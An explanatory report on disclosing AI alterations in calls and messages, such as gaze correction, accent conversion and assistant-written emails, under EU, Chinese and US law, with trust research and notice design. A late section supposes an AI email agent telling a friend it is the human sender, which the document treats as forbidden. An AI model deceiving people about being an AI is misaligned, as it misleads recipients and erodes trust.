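Light retouching belongs in the left-hand column, along with the other minor cosmetic edits in the Commission's full list. Narrowing the jaw or enlarging the eyes is probably a substantial facial modification. A filter that lightens the skin could belong in either column, depending on its strength.

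Red-eye removal is the closest example for gaze correction, because it also changes the eyes to undo an effect of the camera. This is a good argument for exempting software that corrects only for the camera's position. But removing red-eye doesn't change where someone seems to be looking. Software that makes a person reading a script appear to look at the listener changes what the picture conveys, so it probably needs a mark.

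If a product can make both minor and substantial changes, its provider has to mark only the substantial ones. Microsoft might therefore mark video from its "Teleprompter" eye contact setting but not from "Standard".

Accent conversion is more likely to need a mark, because the listener hears newly synthesised speech in the speaker's own voice. The Commission listed speech in a specific person's voice, though it probably had voice cloning in mind. A new accent also changes the style of speech, which can be enough to require a mark, although a provider could object that the speaker's words and meaning stay the same.

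The Commission exempts AI content that only transforms a disabled person's own input to help them communicate. Its examples are customised synthetic voices and communication devices for people who have difficulty speaking. Software that smooths a stammer would probably qualify too. Gaze correction for an autistic user is a weaker case, because the user can communicate without it.

This exemption applies to marking, and the Commission gives no matching example for deepfakes. A lawyer who can no longer speak and uses a synthetic copy of their old voice at work would have to argue that the copy misleads nobody.

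Live calls may qualify for another exemption, which covers short-lived content generated in real time, as in video games and virtual reality. It has three conditions:

1. Nobody records, stores or passes on the content.
2. Marking is not technically feasible.
3. The people exposed know that AI has generated or altered the content, for example from a notice at the start of the session.

Under the third condition, a tool maker can leave out the hidden mark only if people get a notice they can perceive, so it can't use this exemption to keep an alteration secret. The first condition is hard to guarantee, because the provider of a gaze-correction tool usually can't tell whether the interviewer is recording the call.

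Even if the video were properly marked, the interviewer wouldn't notice the mark during the interview. To find it, they would have to suspect an alteration and then check the video with a detector. The Commission accepts this limitation for marking, but doesn't let deployers rely on hidden marks to disclose a deepfake.

### Is the result a deepfake?

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition covers more than impersonation. One of the European Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results.

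The legal question is whether the content could mislead the people likely to see or hear it into thinking it is authentic or truthful. Misleading some of those people may be enough, which matters for call centres because their customers include older people and others who know little about AI. The deployer doesn't need to intend to mislead anyone, although the traditional moral definition of deception requires intent.

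Small changes usually don't turn a recording or video into a deepfake. The Commission gives lighting, noise reduction and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" as examples, but says context matters. Light retouching on an ordinary sales call should therefore need no label. But if the seller is demonstrating a skin cream on their own face, the same retouching could mislead customers about the product.

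The most useful example for accent conversion is a radio broadcast in which AI evens out the volume and removes noise. The Commission says this is not a deepfake as long as the speakers' words and "their way of speaking" stay the same. Accent conversion changes the way a person speaks, so a company can't rely on the example.

However, falling outside a safe example doesn't make something a deepfake. The company could argue that the agent is real, the words are the agent's own and few customers care about the accent. But most customers will wrongly assume that they are hearing how the agent really speaks, so a company that converts its agents' accents should plan to disclose it. If customers come to expect converted accents, the argument for calling them deepfakes will weaken, because the Commission considers what the audience expects.

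It is less clear whether gaze correction produces a deepfake. According to the Commission, authenticity includes whether content shows people's actual behaviour. Reading is a behaviour, so a consultant who uses gaze correction to seem to look at the client while reading advice from a script might be producing a deepfake. But a regulator might regard a slight change to the eyes as cosmetic, particularly in a webinar whose audience expects a script. If the correction only compensates for the camera's position, there is little reason to call the picture a deepfake.

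An expression filter that adds a smile is more likely to count as a deepfake, because the Commission includes a person's expressions among the things a deepfake can simulate. A filter that calms an angry customer's voice may count as emotion recognition if it infers the anger from the voice, and the company would then have to tell the customer about it. The Act generally prohibits employers from using emotion recognition on their staff.

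### Does the recipient interact with the AI directly?

Text can't be a deepfake under the EU AI Act, and the duty to label AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission says that private correspondence doesn't count as published, even if it's for work. The Act therefore requires disclosure to the recipient of an AI-written reply only if they are interacting directly with the AI.

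Disclosure is not required if a human is the one communicating. A customer is still dealing with customer service staff when they use AI tools to help them communicate. The same applies to AI replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. But a company can't avoid disclosure merely by giving someone the chance to intervene. A system like Sanas' Supervised AI, in which one person oversees several AI-run calls, would therefore have to identify itself as AI whenever the AI is speaking.

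The Commission doesn't explain how carefully a private email must be reviewed. For AI-written text on matters of public interest, it requires a reviewer to examine the substance, not just the grammar. By that standard, the applicant who read the thank-you note before sending it has probably done enough, since the note is short and the applicant knows whether it is true, but someone who taps "Send" without reading the draft probably has not.

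Agents that send messages themselves must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. The Commission gives managing correspondence as an example of a task this covers, and an AI label at the top of an email as one way to comply. An agent might write, "I am an AI assistant replying for Maria Silva." If it wrote in Maria's style and signed only her name, the recipient would know whom it was acting for but not that it was AI.

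This duty falls on the agent's provider, so the exemption for personal use doesn't remove it. An agent that sends condolences to its user's friends without the user's review must identify itself, but a user who reads the same words and then sends them doesn't have to disclose the agent's help. Ordinary out-of-office replies are exempt because they don't use AI.

### Classifying the four kinds of alteration

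The table separates the Commission's statements from what they probably imply. The last column applies only to people and companies that use the tool professionally.

| Alteration | What the guidelines state | Inference for the provider | Inference for the professional user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze correction for the camera's position | Nothing about gaze; removing red-eye needs no mark | Probably no mark | Probably no label |
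| Gaze correction while reading | Nothing about gaze; changes that affect meaning need a mark, and authenticity includes actual behaviour | Probably a mark | Possibly a label |
| Light retouching | Minor cosmetic edits need no mark and usually don't create a deepfake | No mark | No label, unless appearance matters to what the audience is judging |
| Reshaping the face | Substantial facial modification needs a mark | A mark | Probably a label |
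| Accent conversion | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice needs a mark; an exempt example leaves the "way of speaking" unchanged | Probably a mark | Probably an audible notice |
| Reply that a person reviews and sends | Generated text generally needs a mark; a properly reviewed reply is not direct interaction | A mark, unless the text is very short | Nothing |
| Reply that an agent sends | The agent must disclose that it is AI and whom it acts for | A notice built into the agent, and a mark unless the text is very short | Nothing further for private correspondence |

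Even if a regulator treated the interview as professional, the applicant would probably need to disclose only the gaze correction while reading and the accent conversion.

A customer who uses listener-side accent conversion at home has nobody else to notify. An employer that gives the same tool to its staff may have to tell them about it, but Article 50 doesn't clearly require the employer to tell the callers whose voices the software changes.

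### What the Code requires on a live call

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on the labels themselves. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that don't sign must show that they meet the same legal duties in another way that works equally well.

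If a live video counts as a deepfake, signatories must show a label containing the letters "AI" at the start. Where possible, they must repeat it at regular intervals, and at least after interruptions, because some viewers may join late. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage signatories to keep the label on screen throughout and to state what the software has changed, such as the face. The EU provides a free icon that reads "AI modified" for altered content.

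A spoken announcement can't replace the visual label. If a consultant's video counts as a deepfake, telling the client "I'm using software that corrects my eyes" would not meet the Code, even though most people would consider it honest. For content that stays within a company, such as employee training videos, a notice in the meeting software or the room is enough if people get it before they see the deepfake. An interview with an outside applicant probably doesn't qualify as internal content.

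On an audio-only call, the notice has to be a short spoken disclaimer in plain language at the start, either in the language of the call or in English. For long or live audio, signatories should add reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions, so a customer who returns from five minutes on hold should probably hear the notice again. Someone answering on a smartphone should also see a label, since a screen is available, but the company has no obvious way to show one during an ordinary phone call.

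The Code has separate rules for providers' hidden marks. Audio and video generally need both digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to a file, and an imperceptible watermark in the sound or picture. Both are difficult in live calls because a meeting program may discard metadata from the user's camera software, and it compresses the picture, which could damage a watermark.

Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs no watermark, because current methods can't reliably mark so little text. Many thank-you notes are shorter than that. A formatted email may still need metadata, since the Code requires it for text in files that can carry it.

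### China puts more of the duty on the service

China regulates these tools mainly through two sets of rules. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services took effect in January 2023, and the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content followed in September 2025. "Deep synthesis" includes software that converts a voice, edits its attributes or manipulates a face, so the term covers most of the alterations in the interview example.

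Service providers must add a conspicuous label when their output could confuse or mislead the public. This includes generating or imitating a voice or face, manipulating a face, and editing either in a way that significantly changes someone's identifying features. For other alterations, providers must offer users a way to add a label and remind them that it exists. Both duties apply even if the user would rather not disclose the alteration. In the EU, by contrast, the deployer must show people a deepfake label.

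Accent conversion is again a borderline case. It keeps the speaker's own voice, which suggests it doesn't significantly change their identifying features, but an accent can identify someone's region or country. Correcting a gaze by a few degrees is less likely to count as a significant change. It is also unclear how the rules apply to a private video call, because the 2025 measures mostly cover files people download and content they publish.

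The 2025 measures require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. An audio label can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, placed at the beginning, middle or end. A notice at the end would be little use to an interviewer who had already formed an opinion. EU law requires people to get the information no later than their first exposure.

The Chinese rules require providers of tools that edit faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is edited and obtain their separate consent. If a call centre used such a tool on its agents, the provider would have to prompt it to ask them first. Article 50 has no similar requirement, although EU data protection and employment law may give agents some protection.

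### US law asks whether a business misled its customers

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 50. The broadest rule that applies is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in 1983 that it considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point likely to affect their decisions about a product or service. Leaving out information can be deceptive, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

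Converting an agent's accent on a call about a phone bill probably doesn't meet the second condition, since few customers would change what they buy because of it. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company falsely advertised that all its agents worked in the United States and converted their accents to make the claim believable. A telemedicine company that used software to make its doctors sound more certain would also take a risk, because patients may choose a treatment based on how certain the doctor sounds.

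Section 5 doesn't help an interviewer misled by a job applicant. The employer could sue for fraud under state law, but would generally have to prove a knowingly false representation, justified reliance on it and a resulting loss. Redrawn eyes might count as a representation, but if the applicant turns out to be good at the job, the employer has lost little. The applicant is much more likely to face rejection or dismissal than a lawsuit.

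### The American call-centre bills

The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would require call-centre workers to state their location at the start of a call. Workers outside the country would also have to offer a transfer to an agent in the United States. The requirement wouldn't apply when all the company's participants in the call were in the United States, so customers who heard no notice could usually infer that the agent was there. The FTC would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices.

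The bill doesn't mention accents, but it would require a company that uses AI for customer service communication to announce that it is using a "nonhuman" AI or machine. Read literally, this could apply to human agents whose accents are converted by software, and the announcement would make customers think the agents were machines. The drafters probably had chatbots in mind, because the bill also gives customers the right to ask for a human. If Congress takes up the bill again, it should make clear that the requirement doesn't cover these agents.

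Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the bill in July 2025, and a companion bill followed in the House in August. Congress Docket's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) still showed the Senate bill in committee in June 2026, with no action since its introduction. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

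In March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, asked for comments on a similar proposal. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (FCC, 2026) proposes making companies disclose a call centre's location during the call and requiring its workers to be proficient in "American Standard English". The proposed rule doesn't bind companies unless the FCC adopts it. A language requirement could encourage companies to buy accent software.

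States have concentrated on chatbots. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Californians will have the right to speak to a human customer service agent, either within 15 minutes of asking or at a scheduled time within one business day. A human agent whose accent is changed by software would presumably meet this requirement. 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI* describes a Texas bill that would require businesses to disclose when customers are interacting with AI. Neither article mentions altered human voices.

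### What remains a private decision

Whether Article 50 requires a notice depends on who uses the software and what it alters, so the requirement doesn't always match how much is at stake. For example, a phone company may have to play an audible disclaimer before a call about a €5 charge, but a patient who smooths their skin on a video call with a doctor doesn't have to disclose it, even if the doctor needs to see whether they look ill.

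A label required by law may also omit what the recipient most needs to know. If the applicant's video were labeled "AI modified", the interviewer would learn that software had changed the picture, but not that the applicant was reading notes, which Article 50 doesn't require the applicant to disclose.

Employers and meeting hosts can set stricter rules than the law does, such as a ban on gaze correction in interviews. An applicant who agreed to such a rule and ignored it could lose the job even if the AI Act required no disclosure. But in the EU and many other places, employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, so a ban on these tools may need exceptions.

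## Designing the notice, the defaults and the tests

An interviewer may trust an applicant less for disclosing gaze correction, even if the employer allows the tool. Several research teams have measured this disclosure penalty, mostly with written text. Tool makers need to know how large the penalty is, since people will avoid a notice that harms them.

### What disclosure costs the sender

Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues (2019), in *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, asked people to rate their trust in Airbnb hosts from 0 to 100 based on short profiles, all written by the hosts. In an experiment with 389 participants, the researchers told one group that AI had generated all ten profiles and another that the hosts had written them. Both groups gave the hosts an average trust rating of 66.64.

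The penalty appeared when people believed that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest. For a later experiment, the researchers chose 15 profiles that earlier raters thought sounded like AI and 15 that sounded human. Each of 208 participants rated five of each kind. A control group believed that hosts had written them all, while three other groups heard that the set was mixed. One of these saw labels, one saw no labels, and one had to guess whether AI had written each profile before rating the host. The paper's regression results give these average ratings:

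| Group | Human-sounding profiles | AI-sounding profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 69.32 | 71.13 | +1.81 |
| Mixed, no labels | 71.54 | 70.26 | −1.29 |
| Mixed, with labels | 71.27 | 68.73 | −2.54 |
| Mixed, guessing first | 69.41 | 66.24 | −3.17 |

People in the control group trusted the AI-sounding profiles slightly more than the others, while people who were told that only some profiles were written with AI trusted them less than the others. Labeling the profiles widened that gap by only about 1.3 points, which could be chance. But labels didn't restore trust, so uncertainty about who had used AI can't have been the main problem.

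These results support notices that cover everyone in a meeting, because then nobody stands out. The Teams clips also support this, since avatars reduced trust in speakers less when every clip had one.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Job applicants who acknowledged using AI for a cover letter were also trusted less. Gentler wording, such as saying AI had only proofread the work or a human had reviewed it, did not prevent the loss of trust.

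Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports that the penalty for disclosing remained whether people disclosed by choice or because a rule required it. It was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology and considered AI accurate.

An experiment at Macquarie University in Australia suggests that the type of message matters. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), showed 547 people either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. After reading it, participants learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present their thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's help. They then rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7:

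| Message | JT alone | JT with help from AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |

Help from AI clearly reduced trust in the author of the post. For the email, the drop of 0.15 points could be due to chance, but with about 90 people in each group, the true drop could be as large as 0.4 points. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Schilke and Reimann's, but it suggests that someone who says they polished a work email with AI risks losing much less trust than someone who says they let AI write it.

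Participants also seemed to misjudge their own reactions. They rated the importance of disclosing AI at 5.40 out of 7. When asked how they would view a text whose author disclosed help from AI, they averaged 4.17, where 4 meant neither more negatively nor more positively. The ratings of JT's post did not match that near-neutral answer. A tool maker who asks people whether a notice would bother them may therefore get a falsely reassuring answer.

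### From written text to faces and voices

The applicant's thank-you note is text, so these experiments apply to it fairly directly. They are weaker evidence about gaze correction or retouching, because there the applicant still does the talking.

The reasons for the penalty suggest what may carry over. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), trace it through three impressions. Someone who discloses AI use seems to be working in an unusual way, which makes them seem less committed to the work and then less authentic, so people trust them less. The researchers found these concerns in written interviews, then tested the sequence in an experiment where people judged a described situation.

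Commitment should matter less for gaze correction, because the software does none of the applicant's work. Gaze correction also becomes less unusual as more meeting programs include it. But an interviewer who learns that the eye contact was artificial may wonder what else was faked, so authenticity could matter more than it does in an email.

On this reasoning, light retouching should reduce trust in a sender less than a ghostwritten message does, and an expression filter might reduce it more. Both predictions are guesses. The interviewer also has a whole conversation to judge, so one notice could matter less to them than to someone reading a single paragraph about a stranger.

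### Why honest senders may stay silent

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party revealed that someone had used AI, further than when the person disclosed it themselves. They conclude in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy.

Whether it is better for the sender depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that disclosing costs 10 points of trust and exposure costs 25. These numbers are invented. Staying silent then has a lower expected cost whenever the chance of exposure is below

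10 ÷ 25 = 40%.

If interviewers catch one silent user in twenty, silent users lose an average of 1.25 points, compared with 10 for users who disclose. Catching that many may be difficult, since nobody in the speed-dating study consciously noticed the altered smiles. Users who care only about their reputation will therefore stay silent, and notices under a voluntary system will come mainly from unusually honest people and those with little to lose.

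People who don't disclose their use of AI might still reveal it if recipients treated silence as an admission. But recipients would first have to suspect AI use, and Zhu and Molnar's participants judged an email of unknown origin much as they judged one they knew a person had written.

Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations can get people to comply with a mandatory policy by enforcing it strictly with AI detectors. In interviews, this could seriously harm innocent applicants. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants use gaze correction, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It correctly flags 16 applicants and wrongly flags 4, so a fifth of those flagged did not use gaze correction. They would still suffer the larger penalty for exposure.

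Disclosure is more reliable when the program that makes the change reports it automatically. The sender then doesn't have to choose between honesty and a good impression, and the recipient doesn't have to work out whether something was altered. Automatic reports can still expose people, so a tool maker has to choose carefully how the reports are worded and who sees them.

### Five forms of notice

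Designers have few established models to copy. In April 2026, Seo, Cho and colleagues were still inviting researchers to a workshop to develop design agendas for the field (*Restoring Human Authenticity in AI-Mediated Communication*, 2026). The table compares five possible notices for a live call.

| Notice | Will people notice it? | Precision | Interruption | What it may reveal about a disability |
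|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spoken sentence | Yes, if they are there to hear it | As precise as the speaker makes it | A few seconds | Only what the speaker chooses to mention |
| An icon on the sender's video tile | Sometimes, but less often in a large meeting | Low for "effects on", higher for "eye contact adjusted" | Very little | A lot, if few other people use the effect |
| A meeting-wide setting | If they read the invitation or see a notice on joining | Low, because it doesn't identify users | None during the conversation | Almost nothing |
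| An answer when asked | Only if they already suspect something | High, if the question is specific | Only when someone asks | Possibly a lot, because the sender has to answer on the spot |
| A machine-readable mark | Only with software that detects it | High | None | Possibly a lot, to anyone who later gets the recording |

A spoken sentence such as "I have some notes beside the screen" takes about three seconds and can correct a false belief without mentioning the software. But people who join late miss it, and the applicant has to remember to say it while nervous.

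An icon doesn't depend on the applicant's memory, but the interviewer has to notice and understand it. In the Macquarie experiment, participants read a plain sentence about who wrote the message and immediately afterwards had to say whether the author was a human, AI or both. About 4% answered wrongly when JT had written alone, compared with 18% when AI had helped and 22% when AI had written everything. Those participants had little else to attend to, so an interviewer who is listening, taking notes and planning the next question will probably miss more.

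Making the notice more detailed may not help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no AI disclosure, a single line or a detailed explanation. Readers trusted the articles with the detailed explanation less, but trusted those with a single line about as much as those with no disclosure. The experiment had only 40 participants and tested news rather than conversation, but it supports showing a short phrase on the video tile and putting the details behind a click. The phrase should say what was altered, as "voice adjusted" does, because "AI enhanced" could refer to the face, gaze, voice or replies.

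Disclosing only when asked works best as a backup. It relies on the recipient to ask, and a direct question about software may force someone who stammers to choose between lying and revealing the stammer. Interviewers can avoid this by asking about what they need to know, such as whether the applicant is reading prepared answers. An applicant who answers that question falsely is telling an ordinary lie, whatever the software is doing.

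Machine-readable marks are useful mainly after the call. They could stop someone reviewing a recorded interview from treating redrawn eyes as evidence of attention. They could also carry the information the recipient's program needs to display an icon. But a mark that records "speech smoothing" stays with the recording, and people the applicant never met may read it years later. The program should record only which signal changed, unless the law or the purpose of the recording requires more.

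For most interviews, the best combination is a meeting-wide setting and a spoken sentence about anything important that the setting doesn't cover. Individual icons suit effects that could change an important decision and that the host hasn't explained.

### Too many labels, and missing ones

People learn to ignore warnings that rarely matter. Suppose that in 100 calls, 60 senders use harmless effects such as background blur or light retouching, and another 5 use gaze correction to hide that they are reading. If the same icon marks all these effects, it appears 65 times and matters in only 5, or about 8%, so it would be fairly sensible for an interviewer to ignore it.

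Now suppose the program shows an icon only for gaze, voice and expression effects, and the icon appears 15 times, including the same 5 cases where it matters. The icon now matters a third of the time, so it is much more worth a glance. Leaving harmless effects unlabelled makes the remaining labels more useful, and the graded rule already allows it.

Labels can also mislead people about calls without one. If 20 of 100 applicants use gaze correction and only half of them have a program that reports it, the other 10 will be among the 90 applicants without a label. An interviewer who takes a missing label as proof of real eye contact will be wrong about one unlabelled applicant in nine. The same interviewer might have been more cautious before labels existed.

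A meeting program should distinguish between "off" and "unknown". On Windows, it can check the camera's built-in effects and report that they are off. But a separate program may have altered the picture before the meeting program received it, so "no effects" could be wrong. "This app has not adjusted the video" is accurate, though less informative. If most calls would show "unknown", the program should explain once that it can't verify video instead of putting another icon on every tile.

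### Defaults and limits

Good defaults can prevent some of the false beliefs that a notice would otherwise need to correct. Effects that change gaze, expression or voice should be off until the sender turns them on, and should switch off after the call unless the sender chooses to keep them. Someone who wants gaze correction for a presentation then won't accidentally leave it on for an interview. The extra click each time could annoy people who use an effect for a disability, so they should be able to save their choice.

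Senders also need to see what they are sending. A preview before the call should show the outgoing picture beside the original, and the sender's self-view during the call should include every active effect. For accent conversion, a short test recording lets the speaker check that the software keeps names and numbers intact. These checks don't make the recipient aware of the change, but senders need to know about a change before they can disclose it.

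Some people who use expression filters may only want to know how they look. *FaceValue* (Park, Tang and Chevalier, 2026) presents a tool that leaves the outgoing video alone and adds comic-style prompts to the user's private view of their own face. A frown, for example, might trigger a hint that others could read the frown as disagreement. The user can then change their expression, explain it or ignore the hint.

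Thirteen office workers and other professionals used FaceValue in five of their own meetings over one to three weeks. They felt it helped them notice misleading expressions and communicate better, especially in important meetings. Park and colleagues relied on diaries and interviews with the users, so it isn't clear whether the others in the meetings noticed any improvement. Watching themselves can also tire people or make them anxious, and the prompts can't correct for a badly placed camera. Still, the others in a meeting see the user's real face, so there is no alteration to disclose.

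Gaze correction can keep its main benefit while leaving glances at notes visible. This would take four steps:

1. Before the call, the sender looks at the lens and then at the spot where the recipient's picture will appear. The software measures the angle between the two.
2. During the call, it estimates where the sender is looking, as existing gaze correction already has to do.
3. If the sender is looking at the recipient's picture, the software corrects by no more than the measured angle.
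4. If the sender looks elsewhere, it lets the real gaze through at the speed of a natural eye movement.

In the interview example, the measured angle is 9.5 degrees. Notes to the left of the lens would require a sideways correction, which the software wouldn't make. A document below the interviewer's picture is harder to distinguish from the picture itself. If it is 20 cm below the lens, the applicant looks down by arctan(20 ÷ 60), or 18.4 degrees, to read it. That is about 9 degrees lower than the interviewer's face, so the software's estimate has to be accurate to within about 4.5 degrees to tell them apart. A document closer to the picture would require more accuracy, and a maker should test how often the software confuses the two.

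This version should not add random eye movements, which would mix invented glances with real ones. The version wouldn't help an autistic applicant who finds it uncomfortable to look at the interviewer's picture at all. The maker could keep a stronger setting for such users, and an employer can reduce the need for it by telling interviewers not to score eye contact.

Other effects can have similar limits. Retouching for work calls can be restricted to smoothing and brightening, without reshaping the face. Expression filters should be unavailable in medical and hiring calls unless both people have agreed, because even a small change may affect how one person judges the other's feelings.

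The main safeguard for AI-composed replies is the user's review before sending, but people often leave a draft unchanged, as the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did. An assistant could make review more meaningful by highlighting statements about the user's feelings, promises and memories, such as "I've thought about our conversation all week", because the user is best placed to check them.

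### What AI developers ask of their models

A tool that writes or sends replies depends partly on how its language model behaves, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing the behaviour they want from their models. These documents are relevant to composed replies and agents, but they don't cover a camera effect that redraws someone's eyes.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Two of the five values in the Model Spec bear on recipients. One, honesty and transparency, requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The other, care, includes paying attention to the circumstances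 of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

Care for the people an email affects includes care for its recipient, so it would count against sending a cheerful confirmation to a colleague who has just mentioned being in hospital. A model's honesty about its own actions helps less with a job applicant's thank-you note after an interview, because the note makes claims about the applicant. The model can't know whether the applicant really enjoyed the interview, so the applicant has to check that claim. Social norms also give little guidance while people still disagree about which messages a friend may delegate.

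Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Whether to disclose help with a personal message is one such case.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives sending an email as an example of an action that may be difficult or impossible to reverse, and calls for extra care with such actions. This is a sound reason to ask the user before sending, whichever version is current. Asking protects the user from mistakes, but it doesn't inform the recipient that an assistant wrote the email.

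Anthropic has a more direct rule about identity. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It also forbids Claude to deceive a human into thinking they are talking with a person, or to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Anthropic's reason is that as AI becomes more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what it tells them about itself and the world (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

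Suppose Claude is handling Maria's email and a friend writes back, "Is this really you?" If Claude answered "yes" on its own, it would lead a human to think they were talking with a person, which the rule forbids. It's less clear whether the part about denying being an AI applies, because the friend may not count as a "user". If Maria reads a draft, agrees with it and sends it herself, the friend is communicating with Maria, so there is little deception to prevent.

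Product makers shouldn't leave disclosure to the model's judgement. An email program has information that the model may lack, such as whether the user opened the draft. It can therefore add "Sent by Maria's AI assistant" to every message that Maria hasn't reviewed and leave it off the rest. The rule also works the same way if the maker later switches to another company's model.

### A specification for the interview

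The specification below assumes that the employer controls the invitation and the meeting program, and that the applicant chooses the effects. Any label the law requires is in addition to this specification.

| Part | What happens | What the interviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The employer tells every applicant that they may use notes, noise removal, light retouching and gaze correction for the camera's position | What is allowed, but not who uses it |
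| Scoring | The employer leaves eye contact and appearance off the scoring sheet | To judge the answers instead |
| Gaze correction | The applicant turns it on for this call, and it lets glances away from the interviewer's picture through | When the applicant looks away |
| Notes | The applicant mentions them before the first question | That some answers may be prepared |
| Retouching | The software smooths and brightens, but doesn't reshape | Nothing about this applicant |
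| Accent conversion | The applicant tests it first and checks the added delay | A specific notice if the job requires speaking without it or the employer would have to provide it |
| Stronger effects for a disability | A contact outside the interview panel agrees them with the applicant | Only what the applicant wants to share |
| Thank-you note | The applicant adds one point of their own, reads the draft and sends it | Nothing about the assistant, unless the note serves as a writing sample |

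The interviewer's screen shows the same line in every interview: "Applicants may use notes and some video and sound effects." Interviewers therefore can't use it to single out an applicant. But the line will also become easy to ignore, so the employer should also explain it in interviewer training.

If part of the interview tests unprepared answers, the employer should say so in the invitation and forbid notes for that part. It can then ask applicants to turn gaze correction off for ten minutes, with exceptions for anyone who needs it. This is more honest than allowing notes and then marking people down for using them.

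If the employer adopts none of this, the applicant can still mention the notes. The tool maker can help by making the limited version of gaze correction the default.

### Testing the design

The maker should start with an inexpensive test that shows people a short recorded interview with each version of the notice, then asks what, if anything, the software changed. The answer choices should be specific, such as "the applicant's eyes", "the applicant's words" and "nothing", because people can remember an icon without understanding it. With 100 people per version, a result of 80% correct has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject poor wording.

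The next test needs live conversation. People with interviewing experience each conduct one ten-minute mock interview with a trained actor, who has the same work history every time. In half of the interviews in each group, chosen at random, the actor reads two answers from notes. The researchers also assign each interviewer at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Video | Notice |
|---|---|---|
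| Comparison | Unaltered laptop camera | None |
| Silent correction | Full gaze correction | None |
| Individual label | Full gaze correction | "Eye contact adjusted" on the actor's tile |
| Full specification | Limited gaze correction | The standard line for every applicant, and the actor mentions any notes |

The comparison group is essential, because an unaltered camera misleads people too. A smaller fifth group could use a camera mounted at the height of the interviewer's picture, to show what interviewers conclude when the eye contact is real. The full specification changes several things at once, so if it does better than the others, finding out which part helped would take a further experiment.

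Afterwards, each interviewer estimates the chance that the applicant read any answers, rates their trustworthiness and suitability for the job, and describes any effects they noticed. The most informative result is the gap between the estimates for actors who read answers and those who didn't. If interviewers put the chance at 30% for both groups, they can't tell who was reading, but if they put it at 70% for those who read and 20% for those who didn't, the design has preserved useful evidence.

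Researchers should measure the penalty from these ratings and not by asking interviewers how they feel about labels, since the Macquarie participants predicted little effect on themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, each needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174 interviewers.

The four main groups would therefore need about 700 people. A large meeting platform could afford that. It would be expensive for a small company, but smaller companies could share the work.

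After the ratings, the researchers could reveal the correction to interviewers in the silent group and ask them to rate the applicant again. Any further loss of trust would show whether being found out lowers trust in video as it does in text. The researchers could then compare these second ratings with those from the individual-label group, where the correction was disclosed at the start.

The maker should decide in advance which results would lead to changes. These thresholds are suggestions, and a tool for medical calls should have stricter ones:

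| Result | Change to the design |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 80% of people correctly say what a notice means | Reword it or add a spoken sentence |
| Interviewers can't distinguish readers from non-readers as well as with the unaltered camera | Narrow the range of gaze correction or turn it off for interviews |
| Labelled applicants who read nothing lose at least 0.3 standard deviations of trust compared with the silent group | Replace individual labels with a meeting-wide setting |
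| Interviewers guess at a disability more often when they see a label | Use broader wording or remove the label |
| Interviewers trust unlabelled but altered video more after learning about labels | Show "unknown", and explain what the program can't check |

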